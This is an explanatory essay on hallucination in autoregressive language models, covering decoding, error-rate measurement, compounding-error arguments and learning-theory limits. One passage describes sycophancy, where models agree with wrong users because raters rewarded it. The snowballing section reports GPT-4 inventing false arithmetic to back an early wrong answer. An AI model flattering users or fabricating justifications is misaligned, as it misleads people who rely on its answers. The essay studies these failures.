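# Residual hallucination in autoregressive models, and whether confining their outputs can make it low enough for high-stakes use

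## How language models generate text, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and produces new text by drawing from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Some of their output is fluent, plausible and false, and researchers call such output hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions one consequence, a $5,000 fine for lawyers who submitted research that cited invented cases. One proposed remedy for high-stakes uses such as medicine and law is to confine the model to a permitted set of outputs. How well this can work depends on how models generate text and on what counts as an error.

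### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, including prefixes such as "re", whole words such as "democracy", and punctuation marks. The rules for splitting text into tokens are based on statistics of the training text rather than grammar. If "apple" is a single token, the model has no direct representation of its letters, which helps explain some odd spelling mistakes.

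Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and call it x. Suppose the answer y consists of three tokens: "Canberra", a full stop, and a marker that ends the text. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens already written, and the probability of the whole answer is the product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x)

The probability of an answer of any length, p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p(y_t | y_before_t, x). For example, if the token probabilities for the answer "Canberra." are 0.786, 0.95 and 0.98 (invented values), the answer has a probability of about 0.73. The remaining 0.27 is spread over all other answers, including false ones and true ones worded differently.

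A model is autoregressive if it generates a sequence this way, with each token conditioned on the tokens before it. The product formula is exact, and Kalai and Vempala point out that it holds for any probability distribution over documents. Similarly, a person can type out a finished, heavily revised book one word at a time. So writing token by token does not in itself limit which distributions a model can represent, although it may make some of them require a lot of computation.

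Autoregressive models can also generate images as sequences of patches, audio as sequences of sound codes, and molecules as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds, but most of the evidence concerns text. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of generation methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found the literature on text much richer than that on other media.

The probabilities start out as scores. At each step the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

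p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In an invented example, a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the network outputs a whole distribution over possible next tokens, and that choosing a token from it is a separate decision, called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling divides all scores by a number T before the softmax and then draws at random. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a T above 1 flattens it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from them. *The Curious Case of Neural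 Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling because unrestricted sampling gave poor text. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when one dominates and more when many are about equally likely.

| Decoding rule (invented scores) | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
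| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.5 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| T = 2 | 59.0% | 27.9% | 13.2% |
| Top-k with k = 2, or top-p with p = 0.9 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0% |

None of these rules depends on whether the answer is true. Top-k removes Melbourne, but it makes Sydney slightly more likely than before. Greedy decoding gives the right answer only because Canberra has the highest probability. If the training text had made Sydney the most probable, greedy decoding would return Sydney every time, and it would be easy to mistake that consistency for accuracy. In Aboulalaâ's account, a high probability means that a sequence is typical of the language, not that it is correct.

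### Contradicting the source, contradicting the world

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a positive meaning and described methods that fill in missing detail in an image. For text, they define it as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it to mean a plausible falsehood, with or without a source. In their example, an open model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A definition that covers both uses is a plausible output that is false or that lacks support in the source it should reflect.

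An output can meet one half of that definition without meeting the other. Ji and colleagues give the example of an article which reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. They call a summary that gives the year as 2021 an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. If a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, they call this an extrinsic hallucination, because it goes beyond the source, though they note that the added sentence may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, so a true sentence about China would not count. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses clearer labels, calling output that departs from the input a faithfulness hallucination and output that conflicts with world knowledge a factuality hallucination.

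In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer contradicts the passage but is true of the real world. They propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state which body of facts counts as the truth, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. This seems right, and it matters especially for confinement, because a system that can only repeat a source will repeat the source's mistakes.

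Other wrong outputs come from failed reasoning. Kalai and Vempala separate arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, which follow from rules, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523. They note that mistakes about systematic facts are often called reasoning or arithmetic errors. The distinction between these errors and hallucinations is not firm. In ten trials, the DeepSeek-V3 model gave "2" or "3" as the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, and a later paper by Kalai, Vempala and colleagues treats this as an intrinsic hallucination.

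Models can also fail in intent, loosely speaking, when training has rewarded something other than a true answer. The best-known case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Krishnamurthy attributes it to human raters, who prefer agreeable answers and so train the model to produce them. Liu and colleagues want to distinguish errors of incentive and planning from hallucination, but by their formal test, any output containing a claim that is false in the reference world is a hallucination. That includes false claims that flatter the user as well as ordinary mistakes, and readers often cannot tell from the output alone which of the two they are seeing.

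The cause of an error matters when choosing a remedy, even though it makes no difference to a nurse who acts on a wrong dose. Checking against a table of doses catches a wrong number whatever produced it, but it doesn't help when an agent has its facts right and chooses a bad plan.

### A rate needs a unit

Suppose a system drafts 100 documents, each with 5 answers of 10 claims each, and reviewers find that 50 of the 5,000 claims are false. The table shows the same 50 errors spread widely or bunched together. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

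| Unit | Errors spread out | Errors bunched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per claim | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |
| Per answer | 40 of 500 (8%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Per document | 30 of 100 (30%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

A vendor could advertise 1% and a critic could report 30%, and both would be correct.

Real systems show gaps of this size between error rates per claim and per answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) scored eight systems that look up passages of law before answering. On questions about the GDPR, the European data protection law, a system that paired OpenAI's GPT-5 with keyword search had unsupported or contradicted content in 1.5% of its claims but in 20.1% of its answers, because its answers averaged about 18 claims. For a system built on Mixtral-8x7B, an older and weaker model, the rates were 4.7% of claims and 21.5%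 of answers. Its rate per claim was three times as high as the GPT-5 system's, but its rate per answer was nearly the same because each answer contained only six claims.

Simple arithmetic cannot convert a hallucination rate from one unit, such as responses, to another, because errors cluster. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three tools on questions about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses, a small sample. The faulty responses from Google's Gemini averaged four hallucinations each, while those from ChatGPT averaged 1.5.

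The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Das and colleagues also report a strict rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts, not those that merely lack support. For GPT-5 with a different search method, the share of faulty GDPR answers falls from 36.2% to 5.3% under the strict rate. These figures call for some caution because the strict rate is higher than the loose one for several systems, which is impossible if both count the same claims with the same labels. Part of the difference between the two rates probably comes from how they were measured.

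Even a per-claim hallucination rate depends on how claims are counted and checked. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 claims that an automatic verifier, a program that judges whether a claim is acceptable, had flagged as false. Many were repeats, leaving 160 distinct claims. Of the 606, the verifier had flagged 235 by mistake, and another 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. Only 284 were true hallucinations, and those came from 59 distinct claims.

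The last complication is that a model can abstain by replying "I don't know". The share of questions it answers is its coverage. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The error rate fell by almost two thirds over all questions, but only from about 76% to 54% over the questions each model answered, so the newer model was still wrong more often than right when it answered. Most of the gain came from cutting coverage from 99% to 48%. That may be worthwhile, but a single "hallucination rate" doesn't show the drop in coverage.

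Published figures do not always include enough detail to resolve this. In September 2026, two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card (the technical document issued with a model) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### Valid answers and permitted answers

Two sets help describe what confinement does. The valid set V(x) contains every output that is acceptable as an answer to input x. For the Australian question, it includes "Canberra", "It's Canberra." and many longer replies. Kalai and colleagues also count "I don't know" as valid, though a user who asks an easy question might not. The permitted set A(x) contains every output that a confined system can produce for x.

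If a developer restricts the system to a list of Australian cities, it can no longer answer "Paris" or "Atlantis" when asked for Australia's capital. It can still answer "Sydney", which is false, even though the confinement worked perfectly. Top-k and top-p sampling are already a sort of confinement, but they choose what to keep by probability rather than truth. If the developer instead allows only "Canberra" and "I don't know", then A(x) lies entirely inside V(x), and the system cannot produce a falsehood whatever probabilities the model assigns. Allowing only "I don't know" would also prevent hallucinations, but the system would have no coverage. To include "Canberra", the developer had to know the answer already, and writing such lists for questions nobody has seen yet is the hard part of the proposal.

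Debates about hallucination often conflate three questions. One is whether the risk is always above zero, and published answers conflict. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, presents hallucination as inevitable for any computable model, whereas OpenAI calls this a misconception on the ground that models can abstain. They disagree partly because they treat abstention differently. Cossio relies on a theorem that assumes every input has exactly one correct output, so abstaining generally counts as a failure.

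A proof that the risk of hallucination exceeds zero does not settle the practical question of whether confining a model's outputs can make that risk small enough. Kalai and Vempala observe that any model that gives every string a nonzero probability must have a nonzero probability of hallucinating, and that hallucinations will be rare if this probability is small. How small it must be depends on the use and on how much coverage users can give up.

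Switching from autoregression to a different architecture would not by itself remove the errors that Kalai and colleagues describe, because their analysis does not depend on next-word prediction. They acknowledge, however, that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

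## Why wrong tokens keep some probability, and how errors add up over a long answer

Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, never returns exactly zero, because e raised to any finite power is positive. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the shared denominator, so the ratio depends only on the gap between their scores:

p(i) / p(j) = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

A token that scores 10 points below the favourite has odds of about 4.5 in 100,000 relative to it. At 20 points below, the odds are about 2 in a billion, and they stay above zero for any finite gap.

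Odds this small can add up because a vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens. For example, if 100,000 tokens each scored 20 points below the most likely token, together they would have about 0.02% of the probability at each step, and the chance of drawing at least one of them over a 500-token answer would be roughly 10%. If the gap were only 10 points, they would together be four and a half times as likely as the most likely token.

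The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Under plain sampling, every token has a positive probability, so every finite string, including every false one, has some chance of appearing. Mathematicians call this property full support. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model with full support must have some chance of hallucinating. That inference is correct, but deployed systems often don't have full support.

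### When the probability is exactly zero

Top-k and top-p sampling break full support on purpose, and one discarded token is enough to give a whole string zero probability.

Rounding can have the same effect by accident. In 16-bit half-precision arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 6 in 100 million, so a token that scores more than about 17 points below the top token gets a probability of exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap has to exceed about 100 points.

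None of this helps much against hallucination. Hallucinations are plausible by definition, so their tokens tend to get high probabilities, and truncation mostly removes gibberish.

Greedy decoding goes further and leaves one possible output for each prompt x. That output is either in the valid set V(x) or outside it, so the risk for that prompt is 0% or 100%. The hallucination rate is then the share of incoming prompts that the model gets wrong, and it changes when users ask different questions or word them differently. Real systems come close to this. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B at temperature 0 on a 400-step task and repeated some runs three times, reloading the model before each run. The number of errors was identical every time. Without reloading, repeated runs differed by at most one error.

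Full support therefore proves that the risk of hallucination under plain sampling is above zero, but not how large it is. The theorem holds both for a model that hallucinates once in 10³⁰ answers and for one that hallucinates in every third answer. Proving that the rate must exceed a particular figure takes a different argument, based on the missing mass, which is the total probability of facts absent from the training data.

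### The exponential argument

The best-known case that the risk is large, at least for long answers, comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slide. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

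P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The slide adds: "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

If one token in 10,000 is wrong (e = 0.0001), a 500-token answer contains an error about 4.9% of the time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) shows that the chance of a fully correct answer falls to one half at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, which is roughly 70 tokens if e is 1% and 700 if e is 0.1%.

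The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising the per-step accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% extends the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, from about 69 steps to about 693. High-stakes use requires a much higher success rate. If the whole task has to succeed 99% of the time, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step can manage only about 10 steps.

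Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun acknowledged to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

Whether token errors are independent matters less than the debate suggests. Let eₜ be the chance that token t takes the answer out of the correct set, given that every earlier token stayed inside it. Then the probability of a correct answer is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), even if the errors are not independent. This product approaches zero as the answer gets longer if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If eₜ began at 0.0001 and halved every 100 tokens, the total risk would never pass about 1.4%, however long the answer. The dispute is therefore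 about how the risk per token changes as an answer gets longer, which can be measured.

### Few tokens carry the facts

One reply to LeCun is that most tokens are very unlikely to be wrong in a way that matters. If only five tokens in the 500-token answer carry facts, and each is wrong with probability 0.0001, the risk drops from 4.9% to about 0.05%.

But the tokens that carry facts are probably harder to get right. If the average error rate over all 500 tokens is still 0.0001 but every error falls on those five, each of the five fails 1% of the time, and the answer goes wrong 4.9% of the time, as before. Concentrating the errors makes the risk depend on the number of facts instead of the number of words. It lowers the risk only if the facts are easier to get right than the average implies.

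Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this reply into a model with two error rates. Of n tokens, k are "key" tokens that depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest follow from grammar and nearby words:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They expect e_non to approach zero as context builds up, so that accuracy depends mainly on k. If k grows logarithmically with n, accuracy falls as a power of the length, much more slowly than exponential decay. If k reaches a maximum, accuracy stops falling.

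The paper synthesizes other people's results and reports no new experiment. Its main evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend appreciably on distant context. A model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on those tokens correlates strongly with its performance on long-context tasks (about −0.96), while its perplexity on the other 91% shows almost no relation to performance. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

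A more serious gap is that a fixed share of 9% makes k grow in proportion to n, so the decay is still exponential, only slower. The gentler curves need k to grow more slowly than n. That seems plausible for a long essay on one thesis but implausible for a discharge summary or a biography, where nearly every sentence adds a new fact. It's also unclear how much the tokens that depend on distant context overlap with those that carry facts.

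### Errors that the model takes back

Models can also correct their own errors. A comment under the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, which Arbuzov and colleagues attribute to the writer Gwern, makes this point bluntly. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can reach a wrong intermediate result, revise it and finish with the right one. In such a case the probability of error rises and then falls, so error does not only accumulate.

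Another commenter defended LeCun with information theory, using p for the distribution of human text and q for the model's. Text sampled from q is typically less probable under p than human text is, and the ratio of the two probabilities shrinks exponentially with length. The commenter concluded that long outputs take the model further and further from its training data, where nothing guarantees good predictions. The post's author replied that the joint probability of n events nearly always shrinks exponentially, and that what matters is whether each step makes sense given the previous ones. The author's argument seems stronger, because text can be improbable as a whole and still true throughout. At low temperatures, a model's output may well also be more probable under p than typical human writing.

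Miranda proposes treating recovery as a two-state process. At each step, a model that is on track goes off with probability e, and a model that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run, the model is on track for a share r/(e + r) of the time. With invented values of e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, that share is 98%, and it doesn't depend on the answer's length. Miranda suggests fitting this curve and LeCun's to systems that check their work with an external program, but reports no results yet.

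Whether it is enough for a model to recover from an error depends on whether the user reads the error. If the model corrects a mistake in its private reasoning, the final answer can still be fully correct. But a wrong dose in the second paragraph of a report stays there even if everything after it is accurate. An autoregressive model can retract earlier text but cannot erase it, whereas some diffusion models can revise tokens they have already written.

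### What accuracy curves look like

Two groups have measured how accuracy falls with length on tasks with one right answer, and the curve (1 − e)ⁿ fits both sets of results badly.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts across eight kinds of repetitive task, including reversing lists, adding and multiplying long numbers, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They attribute the models' mistakes to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In their account, slightly wrong weights add a small error for each token processed, and the model outputs a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

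If the accumulated error points in q possible directions, follows a bell curve in each, and has a variance that grows with the square of the task length c, the accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve with a constant, independent error rate. The parameters are invented (r = 0.0001) and make both curves pass through 63% at length 100.

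| Task length | Constant, independent errors | Threshold model, q = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly. The formula matched most of the measured curves well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switches methods as the numbers get longer. When they made the model follow one fixed procedure, the formula fitted again. They also suggest that choosing a discrete token at each step rounds away small internal errors before they can spread. If so, the token-by-token generation that LeCun blames also helps keep short outputs accurate.

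Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with GPT-5, two Gemini 2.5 models, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Without tools, the models shifted letters along an alphabet, added integers or multiplied strings of quantum-mechanical operators, usually on 100 problems per length. The researchers plotted accuracy against length for 19 combinations of model and task setting, and in every case they could reject the hypothesis that errors were independent. Accuracy held up for short sequences and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, so randomly sampling unlikely tokens from the tail of the softmax is not the main cause of the collapse.

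Hou and colleagues fit their curves with a formula in which the error rate per step rises with the length of the task. Three other formulas with a similar bend fitted about equally well, so the data establish that there is a sharp drop in accuracy but not what causes it.

If factual writing behaves the same way, LeCun's curve underestimates accuracy on short answers and overestimates it on long ones, and a test on short outputs would be a poor guide to accuracy on long ones. But factual writing may well not behave the same way, because in these tasks one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, each step resembles the last, and a model with access to a programming language could avoid the problem by writing a few lines of code.

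### An argument that long unbroken runs must decay

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* defends something close to LeCun's conclusion on different grounds. In that paper, Liao (2026) defines a model's decision advantage as the probability of the correct conclusion, given the model's internal state, minus the probability of its negation. The central theorem is that this advantage decays at least exponentially over a single run of L steps:

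ρ(L) < ρ₀ × e^(−γL)

Beyond some critical length, the advantage therefore drops below any chosen threshold. For example, if each step preserves 99% of the advantage, an initial advantage of 0.9 falls to 0.1 after about 219 steps. Liao proposes breaking long tasks into shorter segments and consolidating the state of the work between them.

The theorem assumes most of what is in dispute, namely that every step shrinks the difference between being on the right track and being on the wrong one by at least a fixed factor. Liao says the paper does not derive this. The assumption is doubtful for current models because attention gives them direct access to earlier text, so a correct result written at step 10 is still available at step 500. The theorem also excludes backtracking and outside checks.

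Two of Liao's three experiments are simulations without a language model. In one, success requires guessing an exact sequence of actions, and the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the sequence's length. In the other, an agent walks along a line and sometimes steps backwards by chance. The third experiment uses Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o in TextWorld, a text-based game environment. Two versions of the agent received identical model outputs, but one had periodic resets and a rule against repeating moves within a segment. That version explored more of the game and backtracked less. This supports segmentation as a practical measure more than it supports the theorem, because a rule against repeating moves would tend to produce the same result whatever caused the agent's difficulties, and exploring rooms is quite different from stating facts correctly.

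### Snowballing

An early error can also raise the risk of later ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* and wrote yes/no questions to provoke it. There were 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. With greedy decoding, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began at least 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No".

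That word commits the model to an answer before it has worked through the problem. Testing whether a number is prime takes many sequential steps, and a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do only a limited amount of computation per token. The first word is therefore often a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. Across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false supporting claims as false in a fresh session, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

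The accuracy figures are less informative than these because every question within a set had the same correct answer. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right, but a bias towards the other word would be enough to produce a very low score. More importantly, the models wrote claims that they could identify as false.

Changing the decoding rule did not help. Error rates stayed high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, and Zhang and colleagues argue that top-k and top-p sampling could only strengthen the early commitment, since they narrow the choice of first word. Asking the models to think step by step before answering worked much better, eliminating errors on the senator questions and reducing them to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. When the models still failed, they usually kept building on an early mistake.

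Kalai and Vempala discuss the related idea that a model may write a plausible opening that has no true completion. They accept that this may happen to transformers because their computation is limited, but they don't attribute it to next-token training itself. They also note that writers seldom break off mid-sentence to admit they have no idea, so a model trained on their text is unlikely to do so either.

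### Later evidence on errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in a model's earlier answers make its later answers less accurate. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, and had to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible.

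Serval's experiment shows the effect in an even simpler form. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger one record at a time, numbering each line, and made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's past answers to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

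In the same ledger, the model's rate of first failure on repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Adding a block of irrelevant text before every message made the numbering fail in every run. The error rate e is therefore not constant, even for this one model on this one task.

The most detailed evidence for ordinary factual prose comes from *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026). Chakrabarti had open models with up to 32 billion parameters write long answers, and used Claude with web search to check each claim. In the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two likelihoods rose with model size, from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter one. It stayed above 1 under greedy decoding.

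Chakrabarti's numbers do not really support his conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. As the models grew, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. The chance after an unsupported claim, found by multiplying by the ratios, fell less, from about 80% to about 50%. The pattern is similar within an answer. On one set of prompts, the error rate of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from about 11% at the start of a response to about 28% at the end, which was still well below the smallest model's starting rate of 63%.

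Neighbouring claims can be correlated without one causing the other, because some topics are harder. Chakrabarti partly addresses this by looking only at answers that mix supported and unsupported claims. He also used a stronger model to adjust each tested model's next-token probabilities after its first unsupported claim. The adjustment damped the tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly in either direction, while keeping their average disagreement fixed. Later unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is good evidence that much of the later error is avoidable, but weaker evidence about its cause, since the stronger model's knowledge enters at every corrected step, and Chakrabarti himself presents the result as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve. No human has yet checked a sample of the automatic verdicts.

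### Recovery needs a signal

Models that reason at length before answering seem much less prone to this. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history did not affect these "thinking" models. GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Chakrabarti did not test reasoning chains, so it is unclear how far his results on factual prose apply to the strongest current models.

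Those models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on writing code for working 3D scenes. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as it did on short sequences. The drop was much smaller when the same model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which suggests that the surrounding software matters a good deal.

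In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-turn data analysis, failures specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and up to 69% for another model. The largest group was turns that were correct in themselves but relied on an earlier wrong result. *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recover from explicit error messages, often after much trial and error, but do worse when nothing alerts them to a problem. A false statement in a report usually triggers no error message.

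Breakdowns can also be sudden, a risk that an average error rate doesn't show. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes an experiment in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to how full the context was.

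Checking each step before building on it supplies the missing signal, though it brings back the exponential formula in another place. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that retries each of N steps up to R times until a candidate passes a check. If a check rejects a candidate with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of the accepted results is wrong, the chance that every step is right is at least

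[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

In their example, with 100 steps, a rejection rate of one half, 12 attempts per step and α = 0.0002, the bound is about 95.6%. To guarantee 99% over 100 steps, α has to be below about 1 in 10,000. More retries make the system less likely to get stuck, but they don't change α, because a result accepted on the twelfth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first.

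## What learning theory proves about the minimum rate of false statements

The errors described so far could be faults of particular models that better training would remove. Learning theorists study what any algorithm can infer from a given set of examples, and several have tried to prove that some hallucination would remain even with error-free training data. Their theorems rest on very different assumptions, and some don't give a minimum rate of hallucination.

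### A truth chosen to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) is the usual source for the claim that no computable model can avoid hallucination. It treats a model as a program that accepts any string and always stops with a single output. A "ground truth" f assigns exactly one correct output to every input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however much it is trained, it still gets at least one input wrong.

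The proof is a diagonal argument, the method that Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. We list all the models, in every state of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all the inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We then choose the correct output for each input so that it differs from the output on the diagonal of the table. The outputs in the table are invented.

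| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₀ | **red** | blue | red |
| h₁ | blue | **blue** | red |
| h₂ | red | red | **red** |
| Truth f | blue | red | blue |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. The result is stronger if the correct output for sᵢ is chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ. Then h₅, for example, is wrong on s₅ and every later input, and each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The same argument applies to one particular model if the list consists of that model's own training states.

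The mathematics is sound, but the proof defines the correct answers only after listing the models, and chooses them to contradict those models' outputs. These correct answers are also computable, so some program outside the list gets them all right. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a given model errs about capital cities or drug doses. It also doesn't allow for a model that can abstain.

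*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) extends the diagonal argument to models that sample their outputs. The minimum error probability it proves is only about one divided by the number of possible outputs, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰ for 100-token answers with a 50,000-token vocabulary.

### An infinite set can be very unlikely

The main reply to Xu and colleagues is *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025). Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. That truth cannot be computable, since the program that computed it would be a counterexample. But they object that counting the inputs on which a model fails is the wrong way to measure risk.

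Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on forever. A model that gets every question after the 20th wrong fails on infinitely many questions, but only about one in a million queries is one of those questions.

Suzuki and colleagues then prove that some training algorithm can push the probability of hallucination, counted per question, below any chosen level. This holds for any truth that has at least one acceptable answer to every question, and for any distribution of questions. The conditions are on the data:

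- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable. (They remark that it would essentially suffice for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable.)
- There is enough data. To know in advance how much is enough, the developer also needs a bound on how long the questions tend to be.

The algorithm in the proof, Rote Memorizer, stores every training question with its answer and returns that answer when the question comes up again. For any other question, it returns an empty string. It works because there are only finitely many short questions, so a large enough sample contains nearly all the ones people ask.

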